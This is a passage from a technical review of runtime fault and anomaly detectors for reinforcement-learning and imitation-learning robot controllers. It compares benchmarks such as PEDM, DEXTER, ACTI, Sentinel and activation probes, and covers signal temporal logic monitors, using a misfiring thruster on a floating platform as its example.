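These averages show that the anomalies matter, but an operator could not use them during a run, because a return is known only when the run ends. They also do not show how the damage is distributed. An average return of 81.0 could mean that every landing was mediocre, or that 58% were normal and 42% were crashes that returned −100 points.

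To detect anomalies during a run, Danesh and Fern trained recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, to predict the next observation. The main version used an ensemble of five models, each of which drew eight samples of the next observation. The anomaly score was the average distance between the samples and the actual observation, and a cumulative-sum rule turned the scores into alarms. They also tested three simpler predictors.

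The AUC, averaged over the four predictors, was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor anomalies in every environment, but between 0.77 and 0.83 for other anomalies. In LunarLander, the changes that lowered the return most were therefore harder to detect. Using five models instead of one raised the main version's AUC by 0.03 to 0.08. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect slowly drifting sensors, because their error is tiny over a single step, but mostly made other sensor faults harder to detect.

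The alarms were not good enough to use. They went off on roughly 10% of normal steps, which on the platform would mean a false alarm every two seconds. The average detection delays were 5 to 7 steps, but an alarm that went off at random on 10% of steps would detect every fault after 10 steps on average. In Cart-Pole, where the false-alarm rate was 18%, random alarms would have come after 5.6 steps on average, slightly sooner than the detector's. The detectors' false alarms may come in clusters, which would weaken this comparison.

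Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered physical properties such as gravity and pole length, then tested whether the spread of outputs from the policy's own type of network could be used to detect the changes. In Cart-Pole, an ensemble reached an AUC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length. In Pendulum, a similar balancing task, the ensemble's best AUC was only 0.619.

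The Cart-Pole tests included a weak motor. Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its output changes, reached an AUC of 0.78 when the motor delivered a quarter of its normal force. DropConnect, which removes random connections, reached 0.92 at a tenth of the normal force. These are severe losses of force, and a policy would probably be visibly struggling before either detector became reliable.

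### Large errors and slow patterns

In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced a detector called PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. It has become the standard for comparison. Each network in the ensemble receives the state and the command, predicts a range of possible next states, and draws samples from it. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the measured next state and the closest sample:

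$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $m$ counts the networks and $k$ the samples from each. Unlike disagreement, this score would respond to a missing pulse. As with a critic, however, misfires in the training data would make a missing pulse stand out less.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that PEDM outperformed the method of Danesh and Fern on nearly all of Haider's tests with altered dynamics. But they argue that any detector of this kind can miss anomalies that span several steps, because it judges each step separately. For example, dirt on a camera lens causes a similar error in every image. Each error may be small enough to look like ordinary noise, even though the sequence is clearly abnormal.

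To test this, they trained policies with random sensor noise and then changed only how successive errors were related. In one version, the error at each step depended on the previous error:

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ determines how much of the previous error remains. In Cart-Pole with medium noise, PEDM's AUC was 0.60. Their own detector, DEXTER, reached 0.89. It calculates a large set of statistics for each sensor over the last ten steps, including how strongly the readings correlate with earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores them. This algorithm splits the data at random many times, and unusual points tend to become isolated after fewer splits.

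DEXTER did better in nearly all of these comparisons, but it sometimes detected little. In Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, both detectors performed close to chance when medium noise with the same one-step correlation was applied to the arm's actual state.

For actuator faults, which detector did better depended on the fault's severity. Nasvytis and colleagues also ran Haider's tests, in which the simulator scales the command, adds random noise to it or adds a constant offset. The scaling corresponds to $s$ in the thruster model, and the offset to $\delta$. The table gives the AUC in Cart-Pole.

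| Fault | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | DEXTER, minor | DEXTER, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled command | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Noisy command | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Constant offset | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

PEDM's prediction errors grow with the size of the fault, as expected. DEXTER's AUC unexpectedly fell as these faults became worse. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to DEXTER's need for a longer stretch of data and suggest combining the two detectors.

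A high AUC did not guarantee a timely alarm either. PEDM reached an AUC of 0.95 in Reacher when the command was severely scaled. But when Nasvytis and colleagues added a cumulative-sum rule, with the threshold set as it was for DEXTER, the alarm took an average of 197 steps in episodes of about 200, so it hardly ever went off in time.

DEXTER's window would also be too short for the example platform. Its ten steps last two seconds, and the misfiring platform commands a pulse only every five seconds, so 60% of the windows would contain no pulse.

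### A stuck engine on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, by Emil Mittag, Richard Dazeley and Peter Vamplew, tests eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander. They trained the detectors on 30 healthy runs and tested them on 20 runs per fault, each up to 500 steps long, with the fault starting at step 166. The same trained policy, with an average return of about 230, controlled the lander in every run.

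They added the sensor faults to recordings of healthy flights. They introduced the actuator faults by changing the simulator while the policy was flying, because the policy responds to the effects of these faults and steers the craft somewhere new, which an edited recording would not show.

In the stuck-actuator test, the lander intermittently repeats one engine action whatever the policy commands. The detectors receive only the commands, not the separate record of executed actions. This is essential for a fair test, because a next-state model given the executed actions in place of the commands would predict the motion correctly, and its prediction error would not reveal the fault. A real platform without thrust sensors also records only the commands.

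The table shows the detector with the highest AUC for each fault. The fourth column gives the share of healthy steps that detector would flag at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured at a different threshold, set using only healthy runs, and a missed fault counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUC | Healthy steps flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
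| Noisy readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 steps |
| Missing readings | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 1 step |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 steps |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 steps |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 steps |
| Stuck actuator | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 steps |
| All changes of state enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 steps |
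| Changes enlarged only when the main engine is commanded | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 steps |
| Changes enlarged gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 steps |

The AUC for the stuck actuator is high, at 0.919, but catching 95% of the faulty steps would mean flagging half of all healthy ones. The density detector responds to the unusual positions and speeds that the lander reaches after an engine gets stuck, without comparing commands with motion. Mittag and colleagues point out that its score measures how detectable the consequences are and does not diagnose the engine. Those consequences would be much smaller with a policy that compensated well for the fault.

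The main-engine fault resembles a faulty thruster most closely in one way, because it appears only when the policy uses that engine. It is also the hardest fault in the table to detect, and the best detector never raised an alarm. Part of the difficulty comes from the labelling. If the policy commanded the main engine on 30% of steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and performed at chance on the rest would have an AUC of 0.65. *OOD-RL-Bench* doesn't report how often the policy used the engine, so it is unclear how much of the low score is due to the detectors.

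PEDM has the highest average AUC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 of the 334 steps. Its alarm threshold is the highest score it gave to any healthy step set aside for calibration, so a single bad prediction among those steps can raise the threshold above the scores of faulty steps. When the simulator enlarged every change of state, window statistics had an AUC of 0.899, slightly below PEDM's. But they raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297, so most operators would prefer them for that fault.

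The cumulative-sum detector had an average AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. Its performance depends on the signal it sums, and the benchmark's version did not use the difference between predicted and measured motion at commanded pulses. The result is therefore not evidence against using the rule on thruster residuals.

### Scores that drift without a fault

The same three researchers followed up with a larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. It compares 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. It also tries to prevent two errors that can make detectors look better than they are.

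One error is to compare scores from before and after the fault within a single run, because ordinary drift in the scores can look like detection. For example, a detector that only outputs the step number would have an AUC of 1 even if there were no fault, because every late step scores higher than every early step.

Mittag and colleagues measured the effect by labelling healthy runs as if a fault had begun partway through. Eight of the 15 detectors gave significantly different scores before and after the imaginary fault. In the earlier LunarLander study, a detector that measures how quickly nearby trajectories separate had an AUC of 0.812 on healthy runs labelled this way. Its average AUC across the nine real faults was 0.901 by the before-and-after method, but 0.539 in a fair comparison.

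The fair comparison matches each faulty run, step by step, with a healthy twin that has the same starting conditions and random numbers. The choice of comparison can affect conclusions as well as rankings. Giving a detector the policy's commands appeared to raise its AUC by 0.09 in a pilot test with one policy and the before-and-after method, but the gain was 0.01 with healthy twins and ten policies per environment.

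Drift can also hide a fault. The density detector's scores tend to fall during healthy LunarLander runs, and its AUC in the imaginary-fault test was 0.376. A before-and-after comparison would therefore underrate this detector, which was the best at detecting the stuck actuator.

Danesh and Fern compared steps before the fault with steps after it in the same run, and so did Nasvytis and colleagues. Both groups started the faults at random times, which reduces the effect of drift but doesn't remove it, because later steps are still more likely to be faulty. Their AUC figures could therefore be too high or too low, and neither paper reports the comparison with healthy runs needed to correct them.

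### Severities chosen after seeing the results

The other error is to choose the severity of a fault after seeing which severities the detectors handle well. Almost any detector succeeds if the fault is large enough. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM's AUC was 0.927 when the simulator made every change of state 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 when the changes were 15% larger than normal.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's results show how this can happen without any intention to mislead. They created 90 altered versions of Cart-Pole, selected the ones in which the policy failed, and listed each method's best AUC on particular versions. If a detector's AUC varied randomly around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its best result across 90 versions would be about 0.95. The ensemble did reach 0.993 for a long pole, but that doesn't show how well it would do on the next altered version. Danesh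 and Fern were more careful, since they chose their severities by how the policies performed.

For the new study, Mittag and colleagues set five fault severities before running any detector. They measured how much each fault changed the simulated runs and set the levels at roughly 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the largest effect they could achieve. They excluded combinations of fault and environment in which a higher setting sometimes had a smaller effect, the simulation became unstable, or the fault occurred too rarely or too often. They kept 39 of the 54 combinations, with only four faults kept in all six environments.

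This removes one bias, but it also means that the study's headline averages cover mostly easy faults. The four common faults are noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. In the earlier LunarLander tests, the best AUC for each was at least 0.919. Delayed readings and faults tied to one command were the hardest to detect in those tests, and each failed the selection in four environments.

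### Does running time backwards help?

The study's own detector, ACTI, uses two networks. The forward network predicts the next state from the present state and the command. The reverse network predicts the earlier state from the later one and the same command. The idea comes from physics, where the difference between a process and its reversal can be informative. ACTI takes the difference $i_t$ between the log-likelihoods that the two networks assign to the observed change, and compares it with healthy runs at the same step:

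$$z_t = \frac{\lvert i_t - \mu(t)\rvert}{\sigma(t)} .$$

Here $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the average and standard deviation of the difference in healthy runs. The final score averages $z_t$ over the last 20 steps.

ACTI had the highest average AUC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Its advantage was largest for the weakest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. But a version without the reverse network, using only the forward network to predict the next state, had practically the same AUC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version.

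Most of the improvement came from averaging. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 and lengthened the average delay from 2 to 6 steps. Comparing each score with healthy runs at the same step raised the AUC by only 0.009, but shortened the delay by 16 steps.

Using commands gave only a small gain because the policies were nearly deterministic. The state already determined most commands, so a network could learn what usually happens next without seeing them. Comparing commands with motion would probably be more useful for a policy that chose more varied actions in the same state, and commands take almost no effort to record.

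The study reports results for the stuck actuator only as part of an average with the three faults in the readings. For robots with several joints, the test freezes the commands to some joints while the others still follow theirs. ACTI's average AUC of 0.958 means that it scored at least 0.83 on the stuck actuator, even if it detected the other three faults perfectly. The same calculation for PEDM gives a minimum of only 0.67, so the averages do not show which of the two detects this fault better.

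The study does give separate results for some other changes in how the machine responds. The table shows the AUC averaged over all five severities. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that the policy swings up, and Breakout is a simplified video game.

| Environment and fault | ACTI | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, all changes enlarged | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| LunarLander, changes enlarged gradually | 0.72 | 0.73 |
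| LunarLander, delayed readings | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Acrobot, all changes enlarged | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Acrobot, changes reduced for one command | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Breakout, changes enlarged gradually | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Breakout, changes reduced for one command | 0.89 | 0.60 |

ACTI's two clear advantages here are both in Breakout. On the two physical machines, the detectors perform nearly equally. Results also vary greatly between environments. ACTI easily detects a fault tied to one command in Breakout but has great difficulty detecting one in Acrobot, so an engineer could not predict from either result how well it would work on a new robot.

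### How far do these results apply to real hardware?

All of these benchmarks are simulated. In the irreversibility study, faults begin suddenly at a known step and continue until the end of the run, and no two occur together. A real worn valve, by contrast, might fail for an hour, work normally for a day and then fail more often. Simulated sensors also lack many of the errors found in real ones, such as a camera mistaking one marker for another. The detector that Stewart-Height and colleagues trained on a real legged robot flagged far too many healthy readings to serve as an alarm by itself.

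As with the reward tests, the healthy recordings should come from the real machine. Newer methods need far less data than the early ones. Danesh and Fern used 10,000 runs, which would take the platform about eight days to record at just over a minute per episode. ACTI needs only 70 healthy runs to train its networks, learn the normal scores and set the threshold, and the platform could record those in less than an hour and a half.

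Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle on the platform, which has 200 milliseconds between decisions. In the study's tests, ACTI took 1.7 microseconds per step, PEDM about 220 microseconds, and DEXTER 4 to 117 milliseconds. DEXTER might be too slow for a machine that makes decisions more often and has only a small onboard computer.

ACTI's comparison with the same step of healthy runs may not transfer so easily, because it works when every episode follows a similar schedule. A platform that has held its position for three hours is at a step that one-minute training runs never reached. An engineer could instead keep separate normal scores for approaching, holding and firing, but the study didn't test this.

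The thresholds need the most work. In the irreversibility study, the researchers set them so that nearly every detector flags about 5% of healthy steps. On the platform, this would be one flagged step every four seconds on average. ACTI's average delay at this setting is 11 steps, while a random alarm with the same rate would go off after 20 steps on average. ACTI is better than this comparison suggests because its averaging clusters its false alarms, but a usable threshold would have to be much higher, which would make the delay longer.

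Engineers can reproduce the most useful part of *OOD-RL-Bench* on a real platform without damaging anything. Software can cancel half the pulses sent to one valve while the monitor still receives every command the policy issued. These runs would include the real floor, cameras and air supply, and the engineer would know exactly which pulses were missing.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires longer tests. The irreversibility study sets aside twenty healthy episodes for testing each policy, which would last about 23 minutes on the platform. If no false alarms occurred in that time, an engineer could be 95% confident only that they occur less than once every eight minutes on average. Showing with the same confidence that they occur less than once every eight hours would take 24 hours of healthy operation without an alarm.

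## What can the policy's own outputs and internal signals reveal?

On the floating platform, the policy calculates each thruster command from an observation made before the valve is due to open. If the valve then fails to open, the policy's outputs and internal signals at that step are the same as they would be with a healthy thruster. A monitor that uses only those signals cannot detect the fault until the next observation, and then only if the policy reacts unusually.

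A failed pulse leaves the platform slightly further from its mark. The policy handles the same offset on every approach, so each command looks normal. Only the number of commands changes, from about six pulses a minute to twelve. Counting the commands would be a simple way to detect that something had changed, and it would work even if the policy removed the offset completely. But the tilted floor also doubles the count, so an operator couldn't tell from the count alone whether the thruster was the cause.

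Published monitors use subtler signals, such as how uncertain the policy is, whether its successive plans are consistent, what its internal activations encode and how the task looks on camera. Most tests involve robot arms whose policies were trained to imitate recordings of people doing the task.

### How undecided is the policy?

Many reinforcement-learning policies calculate a probability for each possible action. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

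$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. If the platform's policy gives a 99% probability to firing a thruster, the entropy of that decision is 0.06. At 50%, it reaches its maximum of 0.69. The monitor raises an alarm when the entropy exceeds a threshold. The reasoning is that training makes the policy decisive in the states it visits, so high entropy suggests an unfamiliar state.

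In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested whether the entropy of an agent's policy can distinguish new situations from those seen in training. They trained 40 agents on four levels each of CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. They kept the eight agents that reached the maximum return and compared each one's entropy on its training levels with its entropy on new levels. Entropy distinguished new levels from training levels with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.76, which is too unreliable for an alarm. Three conventional anomaly detectors did better in most of the comparisons.

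A copy of each policy saved after the first of 150 training updates did better, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.78. That copy had barely begun to learn the game, so its entropy probably measured how unfamiliar the image was, not how well the finished policy could handle it. New levels also contain many scenes that resemble those in the old levels, which limits how well any detector can do on this test.

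Entropy has two further drawbacks for monitoring a machine. First, it is high whenever two actions are about equally good, even in a familiar state. On a healthy platform, it peaks before every pulse, as the platform drifts from positions where coasting is clearly best to positions where firing is clearly best. Second, entropy can be uninformative for policies that command a continuous quantity, such as a motor torque. These policies usually output the average and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and many implementations learn one standard deviation for all states, which makes the entropy the same in every state.

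An engineer can instead measure how much the policies in an ensemble disagree. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro found that this detected altered physics better, and more consistently across environments, than the other two methods they tested.

### Do successive plans agree?

Some policies plan several steps ahead, so a monitor can also compare one plan with the next. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor for diffusion policies. These policies learn from demonstrations and generate a plan by gradually refining random noise. Each plan covers 16 steps. The robot carries out the first four or eight and then makes a new plan, so successive plans overlap. If events unfold as the policy expected, the overlapping parts should be similar.

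Comparing one plan with the next would cause false alarms, because a policy may choose by chance to pass an obstacle on the left in one plan and on the right in the next. Sentinel therefore samples 32 or 256 plans each time and compares the two collections. One of its measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}.$$

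Here $a$ and $a'$ are plans from the earlier collection, $b$ and $b'$ are plans from the later one, and $\beta$ sets how close two plans must be to count as similar. The function $k$ is 1 for identical plans and near 0 for very different ones. If both collections contain the same mixture of plans, $D$ is 0. If each clusters tightly around a different plan, $D$ approaches 2.

Sentinel adds up $D$ over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs, with 50 runs for each simulated task and ten for the real one. The total never falls, so a run that crosses the threshold at any time also ends above it. The 5% limit on false alarms therefore applies to a whole run, not to each step.

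The guarantee depends on the number of runs. With 50 runs, the proof puts the threshold at the second-highest total, which a new healthy run has a 4% chance of exceeding. With ten runs, even the highest total isn't high enough, because a new healthy run has about a 9% chance of exceeding it. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones and end by the task's time limit. On a platform that holds its position for hours, the total would eventually cross any threshold.

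The choice of successful runs matters too. Agia and colleagues had to set thresholds from the policy's own runs, because thresholds based on the human demonstrations caused many more false alarms. They also removed runs in which the robot succeeded but moved jerkily, since including these would have kept the monitor from flagging jerky movement.

### Sentinel's video check

A policy can fail even when its plans are fully consistent with each other, for example by laying a blanket next to the box it is supposed to cover. Sentinel's second part looks for such failures with a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images. The model receives a video of the run so far at about one image per second, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It must write and answer its own questions about the movement, assess the progress and finish with "ok" or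 "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, so Sentinel runs this check only twice per episode. An alarm from either part stops the robot.

The table gives the share of failed runs detected, followed by the share of successful runs with a false alarm. The first three rows come from simulation and the last from a real robot.

| Task and type of failure | Plan consistency | Video check | Both |
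|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic movement | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Closing a box, steady but unsuccessful | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
| Covering a box, steady but unsuccessful | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
| Pushing a chair under a table | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

The plan-consistency and video checks complement each other, but a monitor that uses both also raises the false alarms of each. In the chair test, the average time to an alarm was 9.8 seconds for plan consistency, 12.9 seconds for the video check and 9.6 seconds for both together. That test had only ten failed runs, so detecting all of them is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

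Plan consistency can raise far fewer false alarms than detectors that look for unfamiliar images. When the boxes were an unfamiliar size, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three image-based detectors raised a false alarm in every one of those successful runs, while plan consistency raised one in 7% of them.

The accuracy of the video check depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o worked best for closing the box, but in the blanket task it raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The models also needed the video. When they received only the latest image, they wrongly reported failure in at least 93% of the successful box-closing runs.

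### Reading progress from activations

In October 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues published progress probes that use the policy's activations instead of the external model. Activations are the numbers that the policy's network calculates between input and command. The policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, is a large network that controls a robot arm.

A linear probe multiplies each activation in one layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts the fraction of the task still remaining, using only successful demonstrations. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is the probe's prediction at time $t$ and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run, the alarm score is

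$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

Suppose a task usually takes 60 seconds. After 30 seconds, half of it should remain. If the probe gives 0.7, the score is 0.2, and the robot is about 12 seconds behind schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs across six tasks. Half the runs failed, and the probe separated them from the successful ones with an AUC of 0.91. A classifier also trained on 300 failed runs reached 0.93. The probe takes 0.03 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a large model that estimates progress from video.

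But the warnings come late. At a 5% false-positive rate, the probe had detected none of the failures after a quarter of the episode, 19% after half and 54% after three-quarters. It never detected 36% of them. On average, its alarms came 60% of the way through the episode.

On a real arm, the researchers ran six tasks 20 times each and measured how well the probe separated the moments after a failure from normal ones. The AUC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.87 for stacking blocks, but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. An AUC below 0.5 means failed moments tended to look more normal to the probe than successful ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the activations. But when they trained the probe on other tasks and tested it on the same pouring runs, the AUC was 0.84. With so few runs per task, the individual figures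 seem not very stable. The paper gives an overall average of 0.78, although the six task figures average 0.72.

In the same study, Sentinel's plan consistency had an AUC of 0.48 in simulation and 0.45 on the real arm, no better than guessing. A method that detected 99% of one policy's erratic failures can therefore be useless on another policy that fails differently.

### A monitor that needs only cameras

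*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, September 2026) describes a monitor that uses the task instruction and the last eight sets of camera images, with no input from the policy. The monitor estimates the task's current phase, such as picking or placing, and the probabilities that the task has failed or finished.

To reduce the need for labelled examples, the researchers first trained the image-processing part to predict how the scene would change after a command, using 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings. They then trained the monitor on labelled runs of four tasks: packing reels, inserting electronic components, sorting tools and grasping with a humanoid robot. With 52 labelled runs, the monitor identified the phase correctly 93% of the time but was much weaker at detecting failures. Its average precision (the share of failure alarms that are correct, averaged over different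 thresholds) was 46%, rising to 72% with 100 runs.

Steady output is important for a monitor that other software acts on. In a related model, researchers labelled every moment in each sequence instead of just the last one and penalised contradictory predictions, which reduced false phase changes from 15% to 5%.

RoboMonitor then monitored 40 runs of each of two tasks. It detected 15 of 18 failures while a real robot packed reels and 11 of 12 while a simulated one sorted tools. It triggered no false recoveries in the 80 runs. Each prediction took 180 to 200 milliseconds, but the paper doesn't report how long after a failure the alarm came.

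### Which results should apply to reinforcement learning?

None of these experiments tested a broken actuator, and all the imitation studies count a run as a failure only if the task goes wrong. The detection rates are therefore relevant to faults that stop a controller from doing its task, but provide little evidence about faults that it compensates for.

Erratic behaviour may also be a weaker signal in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning. An imitation policy learns mostly from successful demonstrations, so a small error can take it into states it has never seen. A reinforcement-learning policy makes many mistakes during training and learns to recover from them, so it is more likely to keep issuing sensible commands after a fault, especially if it trained with faults.

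Plan consistency would be hard to apply directly because most reinforcement-learning controllers output one command at a time. An engineer could create plans by predicting the next few states with a motion model and running the policy on each. But if the policy is deterministic, two such plans can differ only if a predicted state was wrong, so comparing them would be an indirect way to calculate a residual. The comparison would not detect prediction errors that don't affect the policy's commands, which might reduce false alarms but could also hide faults.

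Activation probes look more promising, but only for some policies. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that activations predicted progress better in $\pi_{0.5}$ than in the vision-language model it was built from, probably because $\pi_{0.5}$ had learned to produce actions. Reinforcement learning also teaches a network to act, so the network's activations may encode progress too.

Detecting the misfire is harder than measuring progress. The activations of a policy without memory depend only on the platform's current position and velocity, which don't show whether the last thruster pulse worked. A policy with a memory of its past commands and observations could, in principle, encode a mismatch between them. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez's policy has such a memory, but it did nearly as well without one, so it may store little about which thruster has failed.

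An engineer could easily test whether the policy's activations encode the condition of each thruster. The simulator provides the true condition, so the engineer could fit a probe to predict it from the activations. Fitting the probe after training would not change how the policy performs, whereas the version with built-in fault estimates succeeded less often.

Camera-based monitors should transfer most easily, because they don't depend on how the policy learned. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) tested one on a real robot arm with a policy trained by reinforcement learning to reach a door handle. The monitor converts each camera image into a list of 2,048 numbers and measures its distance from the nearest of 3,700 normal images. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which was chosen using 692 labelled images,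 a fifth of them abnormal.

On 467 new images, the monitor flagged 82% of the abnormal ones, in which a hand or an object blocked the view or the arm had strayed from its path. It also flagged about 7.5% of the normal ones. At 15 images a second, that would be roughly one false flag per second. Motion blur caused many of the false flags. The monitor missed a collision between the gripper and the handle, which a force sensor would probably have detected.

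## How are written requirements checked while the controller runs?

A detector for unusual images can flag harmless motion blur and miss a collision. Engineers can instead write down what the machine must do and build a monitor that checks it. For the floating platform, one requirement could be that after every commanded pulse, the velocity in the direction of the push changes by at least 0.005 m/s within 0.2 seconds. This is half the change a working pulse produces. The misfiring thruster violates this requirement whenever a pulse fails, although the reward barely changes.

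### Turning a requirement into a number

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. Its simplest parts are comparisons, such as "speed is below 5 cm/s". Engineers combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and add operators for time. "Always" ($\mathbf{G}$) means at every moment in an interval, and "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) means at one moment or more. The platform's rule becomes

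$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{pulse commanded} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.2]}\,(\Delta v \ge 0.005)\big).$$

A monitor can calculate the margin by which the machine meets or breaks a rule, known as the robustness. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a signal that must stay above 3. If its value is 5, the margin is 2. The robustness of an "always" rule is the lowest margin in the interval, and that of an "eventually" rule is the highest.

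The platform's margin is 0.010 − 0.005 = +0.005 m/s for a working pulse and 0 − 0.005 = −0.005 m/s for a failed one. A thruster that has lost 30% of its force still passes, but its margin drops to +0.002 m/s, so an operator who tracks the margin could notice the wear before the thruster breaks the rule.

The table shows the margins for this rule and two others, ignoring measurement noise.

| Rule | Healthy platform | Half the pulses fail | Tilted floor |
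|---|---|---|---|
| Each pulse changes the velocity by at least 0.005 m/s | +0.005 m/s | −0.005 m/s at each failed pulse | About +0.005 m/s |
| The average offset stays below 5 cm | +4 cm | +3 cm | +3 cm |
| The policy commands at most 9 pulses a minute while holding | +3 pulses | −3 pulses | −3 pulses |

Only the first rule separates the misfire from the tilted floor. The second misses both, as a reward based on position would.

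Noise makes the first rule less reliable than it appears in the table. If the noise in a velocity change has a standard deviation of 0.004 m/s, as before, a single measurement at the end of the window would miss 11% of failed pulses. It would also wrongly flag 11% of working ones, causing a false alarm about every 95 seconds on a healthy platform.

Checking every camera measurement would make the monitor miss many more failed pulses. The cameras take 40 measurements in 0.2 seconds, and "eventually" requires only one of them to pass. If the measurement errors were independent, about 99% of failed pulses would satisfy the rule by chance.

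A better version would require an average change of at least 0.0075 m/s over the last 16 pulses. A healthy thruster would fail this check 0.6% of the time, and the misfiring one 94% of the time. But 16 pulses take 80 seconds, twice as long as the cumulative-sum alarm takes. Writing the test as a logical rule makes it easier to read and review but doesn't remove the noise.

### Requirements that are hard to put in a reward

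Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward cannot directly express some timed requirements, such as "the vehicle must come to a stop in the next 3 s". A standard reward depends only on the present state and action, so it does not reflect how much time remains before a deadline. A designer could add a timer to the state, but this becomes awkward with many deadlines.

In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue that logical specifications can describe complex tasks more concisely than rewards can. In their example, a robot must keep returning to two offices, visit the break room at least once and never enter the conference room while it is busy. A monitor can detect a violation of only the last requirement, because the robot could still visit the offices or the break room later, however long it has stayed away. Rules for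 monitoring therefore usually need time limits.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tests a timed rule on a policy that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16. The reward included the airspeed error but not the rule. In the hardest test, the airspeed had to stay within 2% of its target throughout the last five seconds of a one-minute flight. The simulator added noise and delays, limited the throttle and changed the target partway through.

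The policy met the requirement in 12 of 20 flights and failed it in the other eight. These failures are not visible in the average margin, which was still positive at 0.006, or 0.6% of the target speed.

One monitor predicts the airspeed over the next 0.6 seconds and calculates the worst margin for meeting the airspeed requirement within a range of likely prediction errors. It sets this range by conformal prediction, a method that chooses a width to cover a given share of the model's errors on recorded flights, here 70%. When the software also used the worst margin to correct the throttle, 19 of 20 flights met the requirement.

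A simpler filter, which only limited how fast the throttle could change, raised the number to 15, so some of the improvement may come from smoother commands rather than from checking the rule. Beirami and Islam calibrated the error range in normal conditions, so the 70% coverage may not hold in the disturbed flights where it matters most.

### Checking that a safety proof still applies

A mathematical proof can cover every state in a model, which testing cannot do, but it applies to the real machine only while the machine behaves like the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, by Fulton and Platzer, uses two monitors to connect the proof to a learning controller. One checks that each command is one the proof allows. The other, a model monitor, checks that the resulting motion fits the model's equations.

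They illustrate this with a car that can either accelerate at a fixed rate $A$ or coast. If it accelerates for a time $t$, its new speed and position must be

$$v_{\text{post}} = v_{\text{pre}} + At, \qquad p_{\text{post}} = p_{\text{pre}} + v_{\text{pre}}t + \tfrac{1}{2}At^2.$$

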